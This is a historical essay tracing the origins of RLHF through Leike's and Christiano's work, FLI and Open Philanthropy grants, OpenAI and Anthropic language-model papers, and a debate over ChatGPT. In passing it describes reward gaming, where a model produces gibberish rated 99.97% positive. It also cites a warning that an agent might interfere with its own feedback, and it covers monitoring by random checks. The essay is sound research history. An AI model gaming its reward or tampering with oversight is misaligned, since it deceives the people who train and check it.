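| Judging is easier than doing | Irving, Christiano and Amodei | Complexity theory |
| Ways to give feedback | Hadfield-Menell's group, for one of them | Knox and Stone; Fürnkranz's and Akrour's groups |
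| Training on a learned reward | The 2017 paper on human preferences | Kreutzer's group; work on deep reinforcement learning |
| Agents that help the user judge | Christiano's iterated amplification | None |
| What might go wrong | MIRI's 2015 paper on accepting correction; Armstrong | Research on inputs that fool neural networks |

Leike and colleagues cite the early value-learning writers when they state the problem and when they list its dangers, but do not credit them with any of the steps in between. For example, they cite Armstrong's 2015 paper to support the warning that an agent might interfere with the feedback that trains its reward model. The recursive part of the agenda comes from later work in the alignment field by Christiano, who developed it partly to avoid MIRI's questions.

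Leike and colleagues describe MIRI's research agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, as having "a very different flavor" from their own. They write that even complete formal solutions to its questions would leave a gap between the theory and aligning a real agent. For now, they regard the answers as a source of intuition for practical work. As examples of progress on MIRI's agenda, they cite the 2016 paper that Leike wrote with Taylor and Fallenstein, and one that Christiano wrote with Yudkowsky and others in 2014. Christiano and Leike, the first two names on the 2017 paper, had thus both published on MIRI's questions before turning to other work.

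Leike's change of approach was recent. In the last chapter of his November 2016 thesis, he argued that researchers should assume as little as possible about how future AI would work, and that solving a problem in principle was a crucial first step. His example was Claude Shannon, who described in 1950 how a computer could play chess, decades before one beat the world champion. Two years after the thesis, he and his co-authors wanted a "minimal viable product" and described their research program as ready for experiments with existing software.

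### A lineage written afterward?

There is a good case that Leike and colleagues constructed the lineage in their 2018 history after the fact. They framed their question as the "agent alignment problem" and then looked back for people who had worked on it. Their account begins with Isaac Asimov's robot stories of 1942, though nobody thinks the 2017 algorithm descends from those. They also leave out a disagreement. Dewey had proposed value learning as a replacement for reinforcement learning, and their whole agenda depends on reinforcement learning, but they describe him simply as the first person to treat the problem formally.

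Tom Everitt, who had been a student with Leike in Canberra, joined as an author for the 2018 paper. He had just co-written a survey of the literature on AI safety, and one of the two papers that the history cites as refining Dewey's work is his, written with Hutter, so he could easily have supplied the sentence about Dewey. Bostrom is among the 38 people whom Leike and colleagues thank for detailed feedback, and he may have influenced how they described his contribution. They also say they wanted to combine existing work on safety into "one coherent narrative", which is a sensible aim for a research agenda but encourages drawing connections that make sense in hindsight.

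However, the 2018 agenda shares half its authors with the 2017 paper, and they were describing their own motives only a year later, before ChatGPT gave them a success to claim credit for. More importantly, Leike had already credited Yudkowsky and Bostrom with drawing attention to the dangers of AI in his thesis, which predates the 2017 paper. He also asks there how to align a very capable machine with human values, and writes that nobody knew how to do so even in theory. He therefore can't have first found these writers in 2018 while looking for predecessors to cite.

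An interview with Leike supports the same reading. *Jan Leike on how to become a machine learning alignment researcher* (Wiblin and Harris, 2018) was published in March 2018 but probably recorded in the second half of 2017, since Leike spoke of the 2017 paper as just released. He said one focus of his research was "how can we get a good objective function into a machine?", which is the value-loading problem in engineering terms. He presented the work on human preferences as a small step toward learning what humans value, though he also gave the practical reason that it would help to solve tasks for which nobody could write a reward.

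The thesis and the interview make it hard to believe that Leike, at least, invented his motive afterward. They are stronger evidence than the 2018 history, which is mostly a tidier version of what he had already written or said. Legg's motive is harder to document. His role in DeepMind's safety work suggests a similar concern, but he could have formed it while studying superintelligent machines under Hutter, and his recorded link to the Singularity Institute is a prize.

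None of this extends to method. The thesis cites Dewey once, in a list of eight safety topics, and the 2017 paper doesn't cite him. Dewey's main addition to earlier proposals was a machine that remains uncertain about its goal, so the agenda's treatment of uncertainty is a further test of his influence. Leike and colleagues want reward models that can express uncertainty, so that an agent knows when to ask the user or act cautiously. For this they cite the 2016 workshop paper by Krueger, Leike and others, along with a long line of research on uncertainty in neural networks, but not Dewey, whom they had named a few pages earlier.

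## The grants: FLI in 2015 and Open Philanthropy in 2017

Christiano and Leike both took up the alignment field's worries before they joined the companies where they built RLHF, and some of the money for the work came from people who shared those worries. In 2015 the Future of Life Institute (FLI) awarded Christiano $50,000 to study how a machine could follow human judgments that nobody had made. In March 2017 Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder now called Coefficient Giving, announced $30 million for OpenAI, three months before the paper on human preferences came out. The FLI grant is much more closely connected to RLHF than the Open Philanthropy grant.

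### FLI's 2015 program

The program grew out of a conference that FLI held in Puerto Rico in January 2015. Leading AI researchers signed an open letter calling for work to keep AI safe and beneficial, and Elon Musk promised $10 million. *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015) attributes his donation to the researchers' agreement. Musk had also endorsed Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, as *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (University of Oxford, 2015) notes. If the book helped persuade him, then Bostrom, who named the value-loading problem, indirectly helped fund research on it. That is plausible, but the endorsement alone doesn't show that the book influenced the donation.

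Nearly 300 groups applied for the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants, and 37 won awards. The institute's *2015 AI Safety Grant Program* gives the total as $6.5 million, but the amounts listed in its *2015 Annual Report* (2016) add up to about $6.7 million. Seven awards went to people and institutions that matter to the history of RLHF, or to their close collaborators.

| Recipient | Project | Amount |
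|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, FHI | Research center on AI strategy, shared with Cambridge | $1,500,000 |
| Russell, Berkeley | Value alignment and moral reasoning | $342,727 |
| Fallenstein, MIRI | Aligning superintelligence with human interests | $250,000 |
| Evans, FHI | Inferring human values | $227,212 |
| Owen Cotton-Barratt, Oxford | Uncertainty in AI safety | $119,670 |
| Christiano, Berkeley | Counterfactual human oversight | $50,000 |
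| Katja Grace, MIRI | AI Impacts, a forecasting project | $49,310 |

Together they received 38% of the money. The annual report lists Cotton-Barratt at the Centre for Effective Altruism, but the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence* counts his award as FHI's. Christiano received one-thirtieth as much as Bostrom's center, and only four of the 37 awards were smaller than his. MIRI's larger grant was for toy models and mathematical foundations, including agents that don't resist correction. The grant's summary describes no work on training a machine on people's ratings.

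Open Philanthropy supplied $1,186,000 of the total and Musk the rest. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute grant* (2015), which explains its contribution, describes the projects of Russell, Evans and Christiano as different approaches to the "value-learning question". This description is useful evidence because it dates from two years before the 2017 paper, when nobody had any credit to claim. The label is only the funder's, but Christiano's own summary begins with a short version of the early writers' argument, the danger of a machine that pursues "an incorrect or incomplete goal".

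Dewey, who had proposed the rule for value learning in 2011, helped run the program while he was at FHI. A review panel chose the winners, but he was in a good position to explain to the others involved why the subject mattered.

### Oversight by a person who is usually absent

Christiano wanted something between a machine that acts without supervision and a machine that waits for a person to approve every decision. The first may do harm, and the second is slow and expensive. He proposed a machine that does what a person *would* have told it to do if anyone had asked. The essay *human in the counterfactual loop* explains how this could work:

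1. Whenever the machine needs feedback, it flips a biased coin that comes up heads with a small probability, such as 0.001%.
2. If the coin comes up heads, a person reviews the decision and gives feedback, possibly long afterward.
3. Whichever way the coin lands, the machine predicts what the person would say after heads, and it acts on the prediction.

At that rate, a machine refers about ten of every million decisions to a person. One person could oversee a warehouse of thousands of machines by carefully reviewing a few decisions each day.

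The 2017 system also used a few human judgments to train a predictor, whose predictions it then relied on. It used far more feedback than the essay imagined, though people still judged less than 1% of the agents' behavior. The coin-flipping machine uses its predictions while deciding what to do, whereas the 2017 agents were trained by reinforcement learning to maximize predicted reward. Christiano's grant summary doesn't mention comparisons or clips. It also raises a second problem that the 2017 experiments didn't address, which is how people can oversee decisions too complex for them to understand.

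In Arbital's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data*, Christiano describes how the idea changed his mind about human feedback. He had thought that training with people could give a machine helpful information about a goal defined in some other way, but couldn't define correct behavior for a sophisticated machine, partly because a machine may behave well on its training examples and badly everywhere else.

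Random checking deals with part of that worry. If people label a random sample of the machine's decisions, chosen only after the machine has made them, its decisions can't depend on which ones will become training data. Checked and unchecked decisions then can't differ systematically, so a machine that does well on the checked ones should do well on the others. People also have to keep labeling while the machine is in use, because its circumstances change.

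Christiano adds that most practicing AI researchers never had his original concern. He needed a theoretical argument to reach the position where most engineers had started. The value-loading problem therefore seems important to his route to RLHF and much less important to anyone else's. He also says that his scheme is very similar to ordinary machine learning practice, where people already label a fraction of new data and retrain.

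The Pong experiment in 2017 showed that the advice to keep labeling mattered. Leike told Wiblin and Harris that without fresh feedback the reward model gave confident but wrong rewards in situations it had never seen. Someone with ordinary machine learning experience could also have predicted this, so the resemblance is better evidence of continuity in Christiano's thinking than of a debt to the alignment field.

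FLI published an interview with Christiano nine months before the paper on human preferences. He told Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Paul Christiano*, that people needn't evaluate every decision a machine makes and could concentrate on the "most interesting and informative decisions", where feedback would reduce uncertainty the most. His example was a phone that interrupts a call with a calendar reminder. Because the phone has never done anything similar, it can't predict whether the interruption was helpful, so it sends a transcript to an evaluator at Google, who asks the owner how he felt about it.

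The 2017 software did much the same when it picked the pairs of clips on which its reward models' predictions differed most. This is the closest match between the interview and the later method, but it is weak evidence of descent. Christiano and colleagues compare that step to Daniel's 2014 robotics paper, and it sometimes made the results worse. It also loses the guarantee that came with random checking, since people then see an unusual selection of the machine's behavior.

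The rest of the interview is about Christiano's plan to have AI assistants help people judge machines that know more than they do.

FLI can't have given Christiano the basic idea, because he had proposed approval-directed agents late in 2014, before Musk promised any money. The grant paid for his time. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", the 2016 paper that proposed similar experiments, cites the grant by number in its acknowledgments, which documents an indirect link between the money and RLHF, through a paper one step before it. The grant may not have made much difference, since Christiano was already a doctoral student working on these questions, and $50,000 wouldn't have paid for one student for very long.

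### Open Philanthropy's second look

Two years later, Open Philanthropy tried to work out what its contribution to the program had achieved. Its *April 2017 Update on Grant to the Future of Life Institute* (2017) is unusually frank for a funder's account of its own grant, though FLI's staff read it before publication. It estimates that about eight of the 37 projects were below the bar for funding when Open Philanthropy decided to contribute. Fewer than eight may have depended on the contribution, because FLI might have funded some of them anyway by cutting other grantees' budgets.

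The review also counts eight grants, not necessarily the same eight, to people or organizations in the effective altruism community who were "somewhat likely" to have pursued similar projects anyway. It avoids naming weak or redundant projects, so readers can't tell whether Christiano's was among them. He fits the description, as do the grantees from MIRI and FHI.

Most of the program's 37 projects fall outside both groups, and some may have drawn new people into the subject. Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, said his grant would start work on how a machine can act carefully when something happens that its designers did not anticipate. But Open Philanthropy had become more worried about applicants who mention safety and then carry on with research they would have done anyway.

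Amodei joined the program's review panel as one of Open Philanthropy's advisers and argued for 11 proposals in the first round. Ten of them advanced, and four eventually won grants. Open Philanthropy's staff thought that these four probably wouldn't have reached the second round without him. Two years later he was working with Christiano on safety at OpenAI. If Christiano's proposal was one of the four, Amodei had helped to fund research that he later helped to carry out, but no public document shows whether it was.

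### The $30 million for OpenAI

The second grant was about 600 times the size of Christiano's. Open Philanthropy (2017) recommended giving OpenAI $10 million a year for three years in unrestricted support. In return, Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its work on safety and governance.

Open Philanthropy expected the partnership to do more good than the money. It thought that if very powerful AI arrived within about 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over the outcome than groups that worked only on reducing risk. Karnofsky planned to visit OpenAI about once a week and encourage promising alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research. Open Philanthropy also hoped to improve OpenAI's connections with groups such as FHI.

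None of this is a request for research on human feedback. Open Philanthropy says working closely with OpenAI was more likely to have the impact it wanted than supporting any particular line of research.

OpenAI first approached Open Philanthropy to ask about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. So OpenAI already wanted to do such research before it had the grant. The order of events would be less informative if a funder had first offered $30 million and asked for a safety team.

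When it announced the grant, Open Philanthropy disclosed that Amodei and Christiano were both its technical advisers and that both lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. A critic could reasonably question whether people with these ties can judge a grant impartially. As evidence about RLHF's origins, the disclosures mostly show that the people involved were in contact. The engagement and the shared house add little to that, because Christiano and Amodei had been arguing with this circle about AI risk for years.

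### Cause of the 2017 project, or support for what followed?

It is very unlikely that the $30 million grant, announced in March 2017, started the project on human preferences. Amodei told Wiblin (2017), in *Dario Amodei on OpenAI and how AI will change the world*, that he had joined OpenAI around July 2016, partly because it seemed a good place to think about safety alongside current AI research. By then he and Christiano had proposed training an agent on occasional rewards, with a model to fill in the rest. In slides from January 2017, Christiano (2017) called producing a reward function the "key challenge" and listed feedback from an expert as one way to train a first, weak agent.

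The grant could still have helped if OpenAI hired people or approved projects because it expected the money. Open Philanthropy doesn't say when the talks began. Christiano joined full-time in 2017, so his position could be an example. In that case, the grant would have helped the work happen sooner, but he and Amodei had already chosen the problem.

The experiments were cheap. By the 2017 paper's estimates, an Atari run with human raters cost about $61 in computing and labor, so even Christiano's FLI grant would have covered about 800 such runs. Researchers' salaries cost much more, but three of the six authors were on DeepMind's payroll.

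The paper thanks only OpenAI and DeepMind, not Open Philanthropy. This would be good evidence against a connection if the grant had been for a specific project, but it was for general support, so the omission means very little. General support goes into the organization's budget, and researchers who thank their employer are implicitly thanking all of its donors.

The grant is more likely to have mattered afterward. In July 2017 OpenAI had about 55 staff, and Amodei said that its safety team so far consisted of himself and Christiano, with a third person due to join in a few weeks. He named OpenAI's main donors as Musk, the investor Sam Altman, and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, who gave through Good Ventures, the foundation that Open Philanthropy advised. The three years of payments span most of Christiano's work on RLHF, including OpenAI's first experiments with human preferences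 and language models in 2019.

Even so, a reader can't trace any particular dollar from Open Philanthropy to a language model. Wiblin put the money available to OpenAI at $1 billion. The $30 million grant was 3% of that, although pledges are not the same as a yearly budget. Open Philanthropy was comfortable with the size of the grant because OpenAI had significant income from other sources. Karnofsky's seat on the board may have protected the safety team or helped it grow, which would count as influence on *adoption*. Showing that would take evidence about the board's decisions, and the announcement came too early to contain any.

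### Why funders' choices look like influence

By early 2017 Open Philanthropy had helped fund MIRI through FLI's program and had directly supported FHI, OpenAI and Russell's new center at Berkeley. The same pattern of grants could result whether the funder spread ideas among these groups or chose people who already agreed with it.

In an invented example, 300 groups apply for grants, and 30 of them already want to teach machines human preferences. The funder likes the subject and supports 15 of those 30, along with 22 of the other 270. Preference learning then makes up 41% of the funded projects but only 10% of the applications. Someone who saw only the funded projects might conclude that the funder had created a research program, even though every group is doing what it had already planned.

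Open Philanthropy acknowledged choosing people this way. It described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". One reason it gave for recommending $5,555,550 for the Berkeley center in 2016 was that Russell seemed more focused on the risks it cared about than any other mainstream academic of similar seniority. Russell had been working on inverse reinforcement learning since the 1990s.

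The groups it chose also disagreed about a lot. MIRI studied ideal reasoners, Russell's center planned to infer values from text and video, and OpenAI's safety team collected people's choices between clips. Amodei told Wiblin that he took seriously the possibility that AI would destroy humanity, but he rejected the view, which he associated with MIRI, that this was the likely outcome or that avoiding it required solving some incredibly hard mathematical problem. If the grants had spread ideas about method, the groups' methods should have been more alike. The groups did share a worry about AI, but most of them had it before the grants.

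Links of this kind are also easy to find in a small field. Besides Christiano, at least four winners of FLI grants appear as authors in the 2017 paper's reference list. They include Russell and Evans, as expected, and Stefano Ermon and Percy Liang of Stanford, who received $250,000 and $255,160. Ermon co-wrote the paper on imitating experts that helped Christiano's group choose its learning algorithms, and Liang co-wrote one about a program that learns language by playing a game with people. FLI's grants to Ermon and Liang were for probabilistic inference and for detecting when AI systems fail, so they don't show that FLI paid for either paper.

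Two names from later RLHF work also appear in FLI's records. A Long Ouyang won $99,750 to make programming tools better at guessing what a user means. His summary gives the example of a tool that is asked for a word starting with the letter "a" and might return just "a", which is correct but useless. The same name is listed first on OpenAI's 2022 paper on training language models to follow instructions. FLI also thanks a Nisan Stiennon as a donor in its annual report. These are probably the people who later worked on RLHF at OpenAI, and if so, both had ties to FLI years earlier. But since Stiennon was giving money to FLI, the grant program can hardly explain his interest.

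A fair test would compare applicants who barely won with applicants who barely lost. The two groups should have been similar before the grants, so if the winners later did much more work on learning from people, the grants would be part of the reason. The eight projects that were below the bar until Open Philanthropy contributed would be ideal as the narrow winners. But Open Philanthropy didn't name them, and it couldn't publish the rejected proposals.

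## The language-model papers, ChatGPT and whether others would have done it

While Open Philanthropy was supporting OpenAI, the company's safety researchers moved RLHF from simulated robots to text. By early 2022 it was part of a commercial product, and some of the same people had taken it to a new company, Anthropic. Their papers show how the method spread and how quickly researchers stopped citing the university groups that had developed most of it.

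### From robots to text

Christiano recalls in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* that he tried RLHF on a language model in mid-2017, with help from Alec Radford, a language researcher at OpenAI. The prototype didn't look promising enough to scale up. Geoffrey Irving joined OpenAI at about the same time, more convinced that language was the right area to work on, and started a larger team in 2018. Christiano wanted language models for iterated amplification, and Irving wanted them for debate. In both schemes AI systems help a person judge other systems, which is hard to do without language.

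The team's first paper, published three years before ChatGPT, supports this account. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) describe their work as a step toward amplification, debate and recursive reward modeling. They also give a practical reason, which is that language systems trained to imitate people or maximize an automatic score often write badly, so anyone who wants good summaries has a use for human judgment.

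They began with GPT-2, a model that had already learned to predict text. Paid labelers read the start of a passage and picked the best of four continuations. The reward model learned to predict their picks with a four-way version of the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(b picked) = e^r_b / (e^r₁ + e^r₂ + e^r₃ + e^r₄)

GPT-2 then trained on the reward model's scores, minus a penalty:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

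Here x is the passage and y the continuation. The original model writes y with probability ρ(y|x), the model in training writes it with probability π(y|x), and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose, with invented numbers, that β is 0.1. If a cheerful sentence scores 3 and is 20 times likelier than under the original model, the penalty is 0.3, which leaves 2.7. If a string of gibberish scores 8 but is 10^40 times likelier, the penalty is 9.2, which leaves −1.2.

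Gibberish can get a high score without the penalty. In one test, which used software instead of people to rate text for cheerfulness, a model trained without it wrote strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily", and the software rated them 99.97% positive. This is a small version of Yudkowsky's objection to learning from labeled examples, which was that ordinary examples don't rule out strange ones. The penalty partly answers that objection by keeping the model close to the kind of text on which the reward model is reliable. Ziegler and colleagues took it from outside the alignment field, from Natasha Jaques and co-authors, who had used it to tune software that composes music.

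After training on 5,000 human choices, people preferred the new model's continuations to the original model's 86% of the time. Summaries went less well, because even after 60,000 choices the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Labelers still preferred its summaries of Reddit posts to human-written ones 96% of the time. This worried Ziegler and colleagues, who suspected that some labelers were mainly checking for copying as a quick way to tell whether a summary was accurate.

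One accident resembled an example from an early essay on value loading. A code change reversed the sign of both the reward and the penalty, so the model was trained to produce fluent text that labelers would like least. Labelers had been told to rate sexually explicit text very low, and the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep at the time and noticed only after training had finished.

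### Better summaries, then a product

Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, improved the summaries partly by managing the labelers better. They collected comparisons in large batches instead of continuously, trained the labelers, answered their questions in a chat room and kept checking whether the labelers agreed with the researchers. They also used larger models. People preferred the summaries from a model with 1.3 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times its size trained only to imitate human summaries, the figure was 43%. The models trained on feedback wrote longer summaries, which explains some of the gap but not most of it.

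Christiano led this team after Irving left for DeepMind. The team put the paper's first four names (Stiennon, Long Ouyang, Jeff Wu and Daniel Ziegler) in random order, so Stiennon being listed first means little.

Christiano says that the 2020 paper refined the method until it seemed ready for production, and that Ryan Lowe then led the effort to apply it. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the result, InstructGPT. About 40 contractors first wrote examples of good answers to customers' requests, and GPT-3 learned to imitate those answers. The usual RLHF training followed, with contractors ranking several answers to the same request.

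People preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. For the largest model, imitation and reinforcement learning together took less than 2% of the computing used to train GPT-3. This made RLHF clearly worthwhile for a company selling access to language models. Ouyang and colleagues argued that the low cost also helped safety, because developers are more likely to adopt an alignment technique if it costs little.

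Several people from this history are on the paper's author list. Leike, who had come from DeepMind, led the team with Lowe. Christiano is listed too, although he had left OpenAI at the start of 2021 to return to theory. A footnote places him at his new employer, the Alignment Research Center, and Amanda Askell at Anthropic.

### The move to Anthropic

Anthropic's first paper on the subject, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, came out three months before InstructGPT's. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) proposed that an assistant should be helpful, honest and harmless, though they didn't use reinforcement learning yet. They found that a model that learns to rank answers beats one that only imitates good answers when quality is a matter of degree, as with summaries. The two did about equally well when an answer is simply right or wrong, as with code that passes or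 fails its tests.

They also reduced the number of human choices they needed by first training the reward model on public records of people's preferences, such as votes on Reddit and Stack Exchange. On average this improved the largest model's accuracy, especially when it then had only 500 comparisons to learn from.

At least eight of the paper's 22 authors, including Askell, Tom Brown, Jared Kaplan and Dario Amodei, had helped write OpenAI's GPT-3 paper in 2020. Brown and Amodei had also worked on the 2017 and 2019 papers. Chris Olah, another author, had written "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Amodei and Christiano. The acknowledgments thank Christiano for discussions, and Leike, Evans and Krueger for comments on the draft.

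In April 2022 Anthropic reported a full RLHF assistant in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). The researchers collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harm, and updated both the reward model and the assistant about once a week with fresh feedback. Crowdworkers preferred the assistant's answers to those of hired professional writers about 57% of the time, though the researchers caution against drawing strong conclusions from this result.

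Bai and colleagues also found that, for much of training, the reward rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the model's KL divergence from its starting point (the average of the log ratio in the 2019 penalty). Doubling the gain in reward therefore required about four times the divergence.

By the end of 2022, Anthropic was replacing part of the human feedback with feedback from an AI system. *Constitutional AI* describes using this AI feedback to train an assistant to be harmless, but the researchers still used RLHF first to make the model helpful.

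### Which ancestors the papers still cite

The 2017 paper and its preprint cite 17 works on learning from human feedback or preferences. The later language-model papers cite almost none of them.

| Paper | Robots and game players trained on human feedback before 2017 | Bostrom | MIRI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Christiano and colleagues, 2017 | Akrour's and Wilson's groups, among others | For concerns about misaligned AI | Not cited |
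| Ziegler and colleagues, 2019 | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Stiennon and colleagues, 2020 | Not cited | Not cited | Not cited |
| Askell and colleagues, 2021 | Not cited | Not cited | For "corrigibility", in an appendix |
| Ouyang and colleagues, 2022 | Not cited | For problems with very capable systems | As an example of abstract theory |

Ziegler and colleagues mention "a long history" of learning such models from people, but their only examples date from 2017 and 2018. They do cite researchers who had used human feedback for translation, dialogue and summaries, which is reasonable in a paper about language. Stiennon and colleagues trace their reward model to another field, the study of how to rank search results, with references going back to 1989. This isn't wrong, since Akrour's and Cheng's groups had drawn on similar ranking methods in 2011. The two lines of work shared a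 source and later converged, but this drew little notice.

Citations to the earlier academic work disappeared as later papers accurately cited more recent work instead. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues had to explain where their approach came from, so they credited Akrour's group. Two years later Ziegler and colleagues wrote that they were following the 2017 paper, and that single reference replaced citations to the work behind it. Ouyang and colleagues followed the papers of 2019 and 2020. *Constitutional AI* cites Anthropic's paper of eight months earlier for the details of its RLHF training. A reader who starts there can still trace the citations back to Akrour, but only through Bai, Stiennon and Christiano. Nobody concealed their sources. This is what Merton called obliteration by incorporation, and here the first step took only two years.

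Citations of the alignment field's writers did not decline in the same way. The 2017 paper cited Bostrom, the 2019 and 2020 papers did not, and the 2022 paper cited him again. Only the 2021 and 2022 papers cited MIRI's work. One explanation is that a newer paper can replace an older one as the source of a method, while a reason for worrying about powerful AI goes out of date more slowly. Another may be Leike's involvement. His 2018 agenda cited both Bostrom and MIRI's paper on corrigibility (a machine's willingness to accept correction), and so did the InstructGPT paper, which his team wrote. If so, the citations are evidence about Leike, and much weaker evidence of what his co-authors had read.

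Ouyang and colleagues also cite both works to distinguish their own work from them. They cite Bostrom when they concede that improving current systems doesn't directly address the problems of superhuman ones, and MIRI when they call earlier alignment research rather abstract. Their entry for *Superintelligence* gives the publisher as Dunod, which issued the French translation. Somebody probably copied the entry from a database, so it isn't much evidence that anyone consulted the book.

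Askell and colleagues came closest to using an idea from MIRI. They considered adding "handleable" to helpful, honest and harmless, but discussed it only in the appendix, as a good candidate for a fourth word, and did not adopt it. A handleable assistant responds to feedback and carries out instructions as people intended. They note that others had called something similar corrigibility, and cite the 2015 paper by Soares, Fallenstein, Armstrong and Yudkowsky.

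The citation gap in 2019 and 2020 is also a poor guide to motive. Stiennon and colleagues write that longer-term concerns about "misalignment" partly motivated their methods, and they cite nobody for it. By then the worry was widely shared at OpenAI, at least on the safety team. The word had also come to cover everyday defects. Stiennon's group also used it for the difference between imitating human summaries and writing good ones, a far less serious problem than an AI that destroys the planet.

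The InstructGPT paper gives a short history of RLHF, describing it as "originally developed for training simple robots in simulated environments and Atari games" and citing work from 2017 and 2018. Later histories, such as the survey by Kaufmann and colleagues and Lambert's textbook, include some of the missing names.

### Did ChatGPT need RLHF?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Within two months, Christiano and Habryka were arguing in the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* about how much of ChatGPT's success came from RLHF. Christiano thought RLHF's commercial effect was small. He wrote that imitating good answers works nearly as well, and that ChatGPT took off because it was a conversational assistant anyone could easily use, at a time when most people hadn't noticed how good language models had become. Habryka thought RLHF was approximately the only difference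 between ChatGPT and GPT-3.

Habryka overstated this, since OpenAI had improved the underlying model in the meantime. But Christiano's side of the argument has a problem too. In the InstructGPT experiments, people preferred the model trained with RLHF about 73% of the time over one trained only to imitate contractors' answers. That difference is clear, but a preference doesn't show how much better an answer is or whether a customer would pay for it. In early 2021, OpenAI had offered customers an early version of InstructGPT trained only on demonstrations, so imitation was at least good enough to test on the public.

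A closer comparison is between two OpenAI models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. According to another commenter, OpenAI had trained the first to imitate its own most highly rated answers, and had trained the second, which came out a few days before ChatGPT, against a reward model. Christiano had seen comparisons suggesting that the newer model was a real but modest improvement. One user who had tried to hold conversations with the older model found ChatGPT much better. The newer model may also have been trained on different data, so neither impression shows the effect of RLHF alone.

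Habryka later pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, known as Sydney, which had become notorious for hostile replies. He argued that if Microsoft had trained it without RLHF, as one writer guessed, the next best method had produced something economically unviable. Another commenter replied that Microsoft had probably done the supervised training badly, since Sydney repeated itself in ways that text-davinci-002 and Google's LaMDA, both trained without RLHF, did not. The same commenter sensibly suggested as a compromise that RLHF may do little for a model's good answers but a lot to prevent bad ones, the answers that would most concern a company worried about its reputation.

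### Would another lab have built it?

Even if ChatGPT needed RLHF, somebody else might have supplied it. Habryka doubted this. He wrote that a year and a half had passed between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that no other lab focused on making AI more capable had set up its own RLHF pipeline in that time. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff came from OpenAI. (The gap was really about two and a half years, which helps his argument.)

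Christiano answered that RLHF was certain to happen sooner or later. He said his team had done it before it mattered much commercially, and that others would have done it once it did. For ChatGPT, he named John Schulman, whose team he believed had built it. Schulman specialized in reinforcement learning and had turned to language models after GPT-3 succeeded, and Christiano thought he would have done RLHF or something equally good anyway.

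Habryka found the example unimpressive, because Schulman was motivated by safety too. He guessed that Schulman wouldn't have worked on RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercialization. Christiano doubted that, since he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things.

The papers support Habryka on the narrower point. Schulman co-wrote "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" with Christiano in 2016, and later the InstructGPT paper with Christiano and Leike. His career makes it plausible that RLHF would have reached ChatGPT without Christiano, but it can't show what would have happened without the alignment field, because he had been in contact with that field's ideas for years.

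Habryka's claim about other labs was wrong if it included DeepMind. In March 2022 DeepMind described GopherCite, a model trained with reinforcement learning from human preferences to back up its answers with quotations. In September, still before ChatGPT came out, it described Sparrow, a chatbot that also learned from people's choices between answers.

But DeepMind is a poor example of a team arriving at RLHF independently. Half the people who wrote the 2017 paper worked there, and Irving, who had started OpenAI's language team, helped write both the GopherCite and Sparrow papers. In his reply about Schulman, Habryka had asked for RLHF teams that weren't directly downstream of Christiano's organizations, and DeepMind's team fails that test almost as badly as Anthropic's.

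Google's LaMDA is the best evidence that RLHF was not inevitable in 2022. As Bai and colleagues explain, its developers also wanted a helpful and safe conversational model, and they also collected human judgments. Google had a very large language model and plenty of money, but it asked people to rate answers one at a time instead of comparing them, and it trained the model with supervised learning instead of reinforcement learning. LaMDA is only one project, though, and Google had less than nine months to react to InstructGPT before ChatGPT changed companies' plans.

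University groups, however, had used the same procedure for translation and summaries. Ziegler and colleagues describe Böhm's work on summaries as concurrent with their own, so the basic demonstration would have appeared that same month even if OpenAI had never published its first language paper. These groups lacked a model large enough to act as a general assistant and the money to employ dozens of labelers. It is unclear who would have paid to combine the two, and when.

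Christiano and Habryka's disagreement narrowed when Habryka explained that his figure of $10 billion in extra investment meant a rise of a few percent on a total of $200 billion to $500 billion. Christiano said he would probably agree with that. Christiano guessed that ChatGPT's release would make powerful AI arrive one to four weeks sooner, and Habryka guessed eight to sixteen weeks. Christiano's "wild" guess for his own work on RLHF and early language models from 2017 to 2020 was a few days.

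These figures are about the arrival of powerful AI and don't show how long RLHF itself would have been delayed. Christiano's answer, that others would have done it once it mattered commercially, is also hard to test. ChatGPT convinced most companies that RLHF mattered commercially, so any lab that took it up after November 2022 had already seen it work.
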